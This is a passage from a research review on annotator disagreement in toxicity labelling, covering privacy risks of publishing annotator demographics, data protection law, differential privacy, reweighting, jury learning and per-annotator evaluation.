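Anonymising annotators conceals whether disagreement within a team was related to age or gender. Krippendorff's alpha for whether a comment referred to gender was 0.80 in India and 0.79 in Kenya, but only 0.54 in Nigeria. The Nigerian team accounted for 306 of the 362 comments that a majority thought referred to gender but where no two annotators agreed how. A researcher could use individual labels to check whether one Nigerian annotator often disagreed with the others, but not whether that person was the man or the team's oldest member.

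The loss is small, though. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that three people per country are too few to attribute disagreement to demographics. Even if the man had disagreed most often, his gender would have been only one of many possible reasons.

Team-level descriptions can still reveal a lot to people who know the annotators. The paper lists the Nigerian team's backgrounds as computer science, business and marketing, and medicine and global health, and gives one member's age range as 40–49. Koch and colleagues recruited through professional networks, so some readers may know someone who fits this description.

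The questionnaire about backgrounds was optional, and eight of the nine annotators filled it in. The researchers described the ninth from their own knowledge. Readers can tell from the number of responses per country that this person was on the Kenyan team. An optional questionnaire protects annotators less if researchers answer it for them. The researchers could have asked the ninth annotator's permission or reported "not stated".

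### Individual attributes with consent

Andrews, Joniak and Xiang published much more about each annotator in *A View From Somewhere* (2023). For their main dataset, 1,645 Mechanical Turk workers made 638,180 judgements, each time choosing which of three faces was least like the other two. Each judgement comes with a random ID and the annotator's age, gender identity, nationality and ancestry. The annotators consented to publication and can withdraw that consent. If one does, the researchers will stop hosting older versions that contain that person's data. The researchers carried out a privacy impact assessment but had no ethics review.

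The IDs were enough, without the demographics, for a model to learn how much weight each annotator gave to features such as face shape. This model predicted 67.4% of unseen judgements, compared with 62.0% for a model that treated all annotators alike. Andrews and colleagues used the demographics to show that annotators' backgrounds influenced their judgements of similarity.

The documentation by Andrews and colleagues leaves some doubt about how well it protects people with unusual backgrounds. The charts of nationality and ancestry leave out groups with fewer than five annotators, but the data include each person's own attributes. Unless the released file merges rare nationalities, someone missing from the charts could be easy to single out in the file. In the documentation form, Andrews and colleagues answer the question of whether individuals could be identified by saying that the data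 are de-identified, which doesn't establish whether the remaining attributes could identify someone. Withdrawal also gives limited protection, because nobody can recall copies that other researchers have already downloaded.

### How large is the risk?

Lundberg and colleagues, who managed data on about 5,000 American families, note that academic researchers have published attacks that try to identify people in research data, but that no one knows how often such attacks happen elsewhere. When they tested their own data against an outside source, they found that many respondents were unique in both, even without geographic information.

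They recommend considering the probability of harm separately from its size. This is useful for annotation because the size of the harm varies greatly. An annotator would suffer little if the boxes they drew around vehicles became public. But they could lose friends or a job if people learned their score on a questionnaire about racist beliefs, like the one Sap and colleagues used, or saw that they had labelled insults to a coworker's religion as harmless.

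Labels alone carry a fairly low risk of identifying annotators. In 2006, researchers identified people in Netflix's anonymised film ratings by comparing them with public ratings on another website. But this method requires a second, identifiable set of judgements by the same person, and people rarely publish their opinions of the comments in a toxicity dataset. The risk rises when a file also contains demographics, exact times of work or an ID that appears in other datasets.

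Free-text answers are riskier, because annotators may mention their job, town or family when they explain a label. Their writing style can also identify them. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of four annotators had written an explanation. Its accuracy was about 57% when given one explanation and its label, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% when given groups of fifty.

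This linked explanations to one of four known annotators, which is much easier than finding a stranger's name. But it suggests that giving an annotator a new random ID in each dataset may not hide that the same person wrote explanations in two of them.

AI agents that can search the web have made free text riskier still. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, found that the best agents correctly named 47% to 48% of the interviewees in 822 anonymised interviews. Masking names and similar details gave limited protection. In a sample of interviews where at least one agent had originally identified the interviewee, at least one agent could still do so in 85.3% of cases after masking.

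These percentages don't apply to annotators in general. The interviews were synthetic, based on real people who had published information about themselves online, and they contained far more about a person's career than a typical explanation of a toxicity label. In 1,250 real anonymised interviews, Wen and Li found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up when they checked them, though they had no list of true names to confirm them. The results are still a good reason not to rely on removing names alone to anonymise free text.

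A dataset maker can publish the labels and withhold the annotators' explanations, or replace each explanation with a category such as "sarcasm" or "unfamiliar phrase". Either choice makes it harder for readers to tell an error from a sincere difference of opinion. The choice of categories also affects which reasons readers can see.

### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who is identified or identifiable. A lab that replaces names with random IDs but keeps the list matching IDs to names still holds personal data. Information is legally anonymous, and outside the regulation, only if nobody has means reasonably likely to identify the person.

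Under the GDPR, a lab that collects ordinary attributes such as age and gender needs a legal basis, must tell annotators what it will do with the data, and may collect only what the stated purpose requires. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal attributes such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and scientific research that EU or national law permits with suitable safeguards.

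Consent must be a free choice, and annotators can withdraw it. A free choice is harder to ensure when a lecturer recruits students or when someone needs the work. Asking about politics in a separate, optional form, and paying people the same if they leave it blank, would make the choice freer.

The attributes with the strongest legal protection are often the most useful for studying bias. For subjective tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting political orientation, which Article 9 of the GDPR covers, and national origin, which may reveal ethnic origin. The GDPR gives a lab good reason to withhold individual profiles, but it doesn't forbid reporting these attributes. Totals for a large pool usually aren't personal data, so the GDPR is rarely a complete explanation for leaving demographics out.

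*dopanim* (2024), a dataset of photographs of similar-looking animals, shows how simple compliance can be when annotators' backgrounds hardly matter. Twenty student assistants at the University of Kassel made more than 52,000 annotations. Each received a document explaining their rights, and the published information about them concerns only the task. A toxicity dataset could comply just as well by following the same policy, but nobody could then check its labels for demographic bias.

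Other countries have different rules, so a lab that recruits in several places may have to follow more than one set.

### Middle courses and what they cost

Dataset makers can publish annotator profiles with some of the detail removed. The simplest way is to use broader categories, but this can remove a lot of information while adding little protection. If Koch and colleagues had merged Kenya and Nigeria into "Africa" and published each annotator's region and gender, the Indian man would still have been the only person with his profile. Readers would also have been unable to see the large difference in agreement between the two African countries. To put every man in a group of three, Koch and colleagues would have had to drop country altogether.

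Coarse or combined categories can also mislead people who don't read the documentation. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) points out that many fairness papers compare men and women in a popular dataset of German loan applicants, even though its documentation shows that sex can't be reliably recovered from the data.

Another compromise is to ask annotators less sensitive questions. *When the Majority is Wrong* reports that asking about people's online preferences helped a model predict their ratings and was less invasive than asking about demographics. But according to *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), seemingly harmless survey answers predicted annotators' demographics much better than chance, especially race and gender. A lab that drops the race column but publishes the survey answers may still reveal annotators'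 race.

Optional questions respect annotators' wishes, but those who skip a question may differ from those who answer. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators answer a question about politics, and 8 of those 80 say they are conservative. The published figure would be 10%, but the true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. Asking for consent to publish individual profiles can leave similar gaps. A gay annotator in a country that punishes homosexuality has good reason to refuse, so the published profiles may leave out the people most at risk. Annotators who agree have chosen to take the risk, but their consent does not reduce it.

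Controlled access keeps the data intact and limits who can see them. Lundberg and colleagues worked with a study of American families that has two tiers of access. For the basic files, researchers agree to terms and propose a suitable project. For more sensitive data, they also need ethics approval, training, a signed contract and a data protection plan, and they receive only the variables they need. Several thousand researchers have used the system, so research is still possible under these controls.

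Controlled access takes time for both applicants and reviewers, and a small lab may have nobody to review applications five years later. A developer choosing between two toxicity benchmarks is also unlikely to apply for access just to check who labelled them. Controlled access therefore works better alongside public totals for the annotator pool than in place of them.

Group-level tables are quicker to use. The dataset's makers can run the comparisons themselves, including a regression with annotator baselines, and publish the results without linking anyone's labels to their background. But readers then have to trust the analysis. If Pei and Jurgens had published only their estimates for POPQUORN, nobody could have checked them by refitting the model.

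Tables also need checking for small groups. In the imaginary dataset, 15 of the 24 student annotators placed themselves on the left, 6 in the centre and 3 on the right. Replacing the 3 with "fewer than five" would not hide it, because readers could subtract the other two figures from 24. The makers would have to hide a second figure or merge two groups.

Adding random noise can give a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Roughly, it means that the published results would have been almost as likely if any one person had been left out of the data. A standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of

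√2 × Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one person can change the published number, and ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting people more.

With ε set to 1, the noise in a count of annotators has a standard deviation of about 1.4, because removing one person changes the count by 1. Noise of that size hardly matters in a pool of 1,645, but it could change the reported number of students with a migrant background from five to three or seven.

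Noise distorts statistics about labels far more, because each annotator contributes many labels. In the same dataset, the five students gave 1,500 labels, of which 465 (31%) were "toxic". One student could have given up to 300 of the toxic labels, so the noise would have a standard deviation of about 424 labels, or 28 percentage points. This is much larger than the 9-point gap between this group and the other students. With 500 annotators in the group, each giving 300 labels, the noise would shrink to about 0.3 points.

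Lundberg and colleagues rejected differential privacy as unworkable for their family data, partly because the data contained almost 13,000 variables and researchers needed to be free to build their own models. Most annotation datasets have far fewer variables, so the number of annotators is the greater obstacle to using it there.

Recruiting more annotators would make unique profiles rarer and noise less harmful. Orlikowski and colleagues mention it as one way to reduce privacy risks, but only if researchers also combine their models' predictions for individuals. Recruiting more annotators is expensive, and it does little for someone who is still the only member of a group.

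A lab with a few dozen annotators could publish individual labels under random IDs, totals for the whole pool, and its own group comparisons, and let researchers apply for the file that links labels to backgrounds. It would have to check these releases together, because two tables that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined. For example, if the lab published the labelling rate for the only man on a team, readers could calculate the same rate for each random ID and find his.

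## What does disclosure leave unsolved, and what else can be done?

Good documentation shows readers how a dataset got its labels, but it doesn't change them. Suppose the makers of the imaginary forum dataset, with its 24 student annotators, had disclosed everything they knew. Several problems would remain:

- Nobody with a migrant background labelled 1,152 of the comments. Readers can learn that these views are missing, but not what they would have been.
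- If the makers had released only gold labels, readers would know that five annotators had a migrant background, but not how often the others outvoted them.
- Annotators with a migrant background called 31% of their comments toxic, and the others 22%. Neither figure tells the university which group its filter should follow.
- Scores that researchers have already published stay as they are. Rescoring a model requires individual labels and the model's original answers, and either may be gone.

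Published scores can greatly overstate how well a model performs. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which a toxicity model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers properly counted labels from outside the majority. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because no single answer can match every annotator when they disagree.

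### Recruiting for the task

Dataset makers can recruit a pool of annotators that matches the population, or look for annotators from the groups that the items concern. A representative pool is the right choice for estimating what people in general think, but it could reveal almost nothing about how a small group reads a comment. If Ukrainian refugees make up 3% of a country's population and five random residents label the Warsaw comment, there is only a 14% chance that at least one of the five is a refugee.

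Quotas also balance only the attributes they cover. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but this doesn't guarantee balance on education or politics.

*When the Majority is Wrong* suggests that dataset makers who can't recruit a fully representative pool should prioritize the attributes that affect ratings most, such as race. The advice is sensible, but the paper's own evidence for race is thin. When a model's only information about an annotator was their race, its predictions of their ratings were off by an average of 0.88 points on a five-point scale, the same as with no information about the annotator. Information on whether the annotator considered toxic comments a problem was hardly more useful (0.87).

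Targeted recruitment requires dataset makers to decide whom an item concerns. The Warsaw comment is about both Ukrainian refugees and a Pride parade, so it also concerns LGBTQ people in Poland. Refugees who volunteer to read insults about refugees may also differ from those who don't. *When the Majority is Wrong* points out that this kind of recruitment is dangerous in some countries, since members of a persecuted group may be unable to identify themselves safely.

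### How many annotators does each group need?

For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two groups on a single comment, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

annotators, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that would call the comment toxic. If the shares are 0.3 and 0.7, n is 21. If they are 0.4 and 0.6, n is 95.

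The table shows what this would cost for the 2,400 forum comments if each label took 30 seconds and annotators earned $15 an hour, the median in the union's survey of US data workers.

| Design | Labels per comment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 3 | $900 |
| 21 from each of two groups | 42 | $12,600 |
| 95 from each of two groups | 190 | $57,000 |
| 21 from each of 30 groups | 630 | $189,000 |

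Thirty is the number of groups in DIVE, the dataset of AI-generated images. The costs leave out platform fees, recruitment and checking.

Finding enough people may be harder than paying them. If each annotator labels 300 comments, collecting 21 labels per comment from each group requires 168 people per group. The forum dataset had only five students with a migrant background. People with a specific combination of attributes are even harder to find. Gordon and colleagues used a dataset with 17,280 annotators, but the 11,262 in their test set included only 54 conservative Hispanic men.

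A cheaper design is to collect three labels for every comment and add 39 more only where the vote splits. If a fifth of the comments had split votes, this would cost about $3,240. However, three annotators who all miss a coded insult will agree that the comment is harmless, so the makers should also send a random sample of undisputed comments to the larger panel.

Some uses need far fewer labels. A few per comment are enough to estimate the average gap between two groups across the whole dataset, provided they come from many different people.

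### Reweighting the labels

Survey researchers rarely get a perfectly representative sample, so they give extra weight to people from groups that are too small in it. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply this idea to annotators. Each annotator in group s gets the weight

w_s = P_s / S_s

where P_s is the group's share of the target population and S_s is its share of the annotator pool.

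Take the two groups from the majority-vote example, where 30% of group A and 70% of group B find a comment toxic. In a pool that is 80% group A, 38% of labels will be "toxic". If the target population is evenly split, annotators from A get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and those from B get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted rate is then

0.8 × 0.625 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.7 = 0.50

which is the correct figure for that population. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on a few people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted annotators who would give about the same precision.

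| Pool of 100 annotators | Unweighted toxic rate | Weighted toxic rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from A, 20 from B | 0.38 | 0.50 | 64 |
| 95 from A, 5 from B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 19 |
| All from A | 0.30 | Impossible | None |

When group B is absent, S_B is 0, so its weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. A different formula wouldn't help, because no weighting of group A's labels can reveal that 70% of group B would object.

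The same thing happens with any comment that nobody from group B labelled, even when the pool includes both groups. If one of a comment's five annotators is from group B, that person's vote counts as much as the other four votes combined.

Eckman and colleagues tested a version of reweighting that copies labels from the underrepresented group. They took 3,000 real tweets and simulated two types of annotator, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. Their representative dataset had six labels from each type per tweet. They then deleted three of the stricter type's labels for each tweet and tried to correct the imbalance by duplicating the remaining three.

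For offensive language, a model trained on the repaired data was about as accurate at estimating the share of people who would object as one trained on the representative data. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the repair helped on the most disputed tweets but not on the full set. The models' F1 scores for offensive language hardly differed between datasets, so a developer who looked only at F1 wouldn't have noticed that the annotator pool was unbalanced.

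This simulation was a favourable test, because the two types were the only source of bias and the researchers knew everyone's type. With real annotators, reweighting helps only if the recorded attributes are related to the labels and reliable population figures exist for those attributes. Official statistics usually cover age and sex, but not how harmful people think hate speech is.

Reweighting also can't determine whose judgement should count, because someone has to choose the target population before using the formula. If that population were 80% group A, every weight would be 1 and the toxic rate would stay at 0.38.

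### Models that keep annotators apart

Some researchers train models on individual annotators' labels to preserve minority views until someone decides how to combine the annotators' judgements. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gave a BERT model a separate output for each annotator, with most of the model's layers shared. On 27,665 social media posts labelled for hate speech by 18 annotators, the majority vote of these outputs matched the human majority with an F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a model trained on majority votes.

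Results for emotions were mixed, with gains on two of six. Many of the 82 annotators had labelled too few examples of an emotion for the model to learn how they label it. The separate outputs were more useful for estimating uncertainty, since disagreement among them usually tracked disagreement among the annotators better than standard confidence measures did. But a developer who takes the majority of the outputs loses the minority views again.

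Jury learning replaces the majority vote among annotators with a panel whose makeup the developer chooses. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's identity and their demographic groups. The developer specifies the attributes of 12 jurors, and the software draws 100 such juries from the annotators in the dataset, predicts each juror's rating and takes the median of the juries' averages.

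On a scale from 0 to 4, the jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from the information about individual annotators. The standard model's average error was highest for Black annotators, at 1.12, and jury learning reduced that to 0.65.

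Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 usable designs averaged 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White people. The 14% change in toxicity classifications that Munir and colleagues cite comes from these designs. It probably overstates the effect of the juries' make-up, because the researchers compared jury learning with a different model. A fairer baseline would be the same model with a jury that matched the original pool.

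*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) automated the choice of jurors. One model predicts which group a comment targets, and another predicts how annotators from that group would rate it. This reduced the error in predicting the target group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. But in a check of 100 comments, the first model identified exactly the right groups for only 58. The second may also have learned to identify individual annotators, since fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator.

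GroupAnno, from Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, has the opposite aim. It assumes that every comment has one hidden true label and treats group differences as errors to correct. For each group it estimates two rates:

- Sensitivity, α, is the probability of labelling a truly toxic comment "toxic".
- Specificity, β, is the probability of labelling a truly harmless comment "harmless".

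A "toxic" label multiplies the odds that the comment is truly toxic by α/(1 − β). If groups A and B both have α = 0.8, but β is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, a "toxic" label from A multiplies the odds by 8 and one from B by only 1.6.

Discounting group B's labels is reasonable if the group often raises false alarms. But if its members recognise insults that others miss, GroupAnno could discount the best-informed annotators. This is a real risk because the method uses the majority vote as its first estimate of the truth. On three sets of Wikipedia comments, GroupAnno was only 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method, which modelled individual annotators without their groups.

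### What newer work found

Newer work supports Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that a person's own labels predict their judgements much better than demographics do. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. The winning team showed a language model as many of each annotator's earlier labels as possible. These examples produced large gains, while demographics made almost no difference.

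Even so, predicting individual annotators' labels was hard. On irony, the winner got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. All the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition can't show how the systems would handle new people.

Adding annotators' demographics helped some other systems a little. In *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues, 2025), it reduced the error on individual irony labels from 31.8% to 31.1%, and adding nationality alone reduced it to 30.7%.

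In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) looked for the conditions behind such mixed results. They divided one hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways. Demographics tended to help most when annotators mostly agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. They then built a model that predicts from the text first and uses demographics mainly when that prediction is uncertain. With new comments and new annotators, its best AUC on that dataset was 87.4%, compared with 87.1% from the text alone. On POPQUORN the gain was larger, from 71.6% to 75.7%.

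This design makes sense for visibly ambiguous comments but is less suited to coded insults. A model trained on outsiders' labels may classify a coded insult as harmless with high confidence, and so make little use of the annotator's background.

Predictions for whole groups are also still weak. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, demographics raised the rank correlation between prompted models' estimates of a group's view and the group's actual labels from 0.27 to 0.30 at best. That is far too low for a model to stand in for people missing from an annotator pool. *When the Majority is Wrong* warns against using such models instead of recruiting more diverse annotators. It suggests using them to find comments that need more labels from a particular community.

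Another option is to group annotators by how they label instead of who they are. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) did this and reports better results than either majority votes or a separate model for each annotator, with less computation than the separate models. These clusters avoid demographic stereotypes, but they can't include a view that nobody in the pool expressed.

### Scoring models against individuals

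A benchmark can also keep each annotator's labels in its answer key. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) treats each pairing of a comment with a person as a separate test case. The test users are different people from the annotators in the training data, as they would be for a real product. In some versions, the model gets a few of the test users' labels.

PERSEVAL reports F1 overall, per user, per text and per demographic group. The separate scores matter because an average can hide a failure. If a model correctly predicts 90% of group A's labels but only 50% of group B's, and group A supplies 80% of the labels, its overall accuracy is still 82%.

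The table shows overall F1 for RoBERTa, a small language model, on new comments.

| Dataset | Text only | With demographics | With a user ID and a few past labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.534 |
| Hate speech | 0.688 | 0.691 | 0.692 |
| Abuse about Brexit | 0.567 | 0.558 | 0.512 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 0.340 | 0.400 | 0.434 |

Only the chatbot conversations show a clear benefit. The Brexit dataset had just six annotators, which is very few for learning about one group and testing on another. Larger models were also inconsistent. Using five of a user's past labels raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 on irony from 0.529 to 0.546 but lowered it on the Brexit comments from 0.502 to 0.330.

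PERSEVAL could correct some misleading scores, but only for datasets whose makers kept individual labels. Scoring each group also requires demographic data. Like the other methods, PERSEVAL does not settle which people's scores a developer should care about most.

### One correct label or several?

Perspectivist researchers hold that an item can have several legitimate labels. Their case is most convincing when no annotator has made a mistake. For example, two people can understand the Warsaw comment equally well and still disagree about whether it is hostile, with no further fact to show that either is wrong. Dataset makers who then treat the majority's answer as correct are choosing whose reaction counts, often without defending that choice.

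Gordon and colleagues want developers to make this choice openly and publish the make-up of their juries, so that people can object. There is also a practical argument for keeping every label, since anyone can calculate the majority from individual labels later but can't recover them from the majority alone.

The case for a single label is strongest in content moderation, where a comment must stay up or come down and one published policy has to cover every post. Under jury learning, the verdict on a post can depend on which jurors the software draws. Gordon and colleagues also acknowledge that platforms could use juries to avoid taking a position and escape blame for their decisions.

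Some dissenting labels are errors, and if dataset creators treat every label as a legitimate view, they will include careless clicks. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) calls for methods that separate mistakes from real differences in perspective.

Critics also worry about stereotypes, because a model that predicts one answer for a whole group misrepresents members who disagree. Many perspectivists share this concern, which is why Gordon and colleagues model individuals. Sanghani and colleagues use demographics in their own system, but warn developers not to treat them as an adequate substitute for knowing what people think.

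Not every perspective should influence a model. Lo and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research, that it could be informative to know how white supremacists view hate speech, but a model trained on their labels would harm marginalised people. Perspectivists therefore need a reason beyond the existence of disagreement for including some views and excluding others.

These objections are stronger arguments against acting on every label than against keeping every label. A company can record all the votes and still enforce one rule. Majority voting also corrects errors poorly, because it removes sincere minority views along with mistakes. Asking annotators to explain their labels, or to label some items twice, would better distinguish mistakes from sincere disagreement.

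A single gold label makes sense when a benchmark tests whether a model can apply a written rule, because an annotator who ignores the rule is wrong, whatever their background. But if the benchmark is meant to measure what people find offensive, their disagreement is part of the answer, and a single label discards it.
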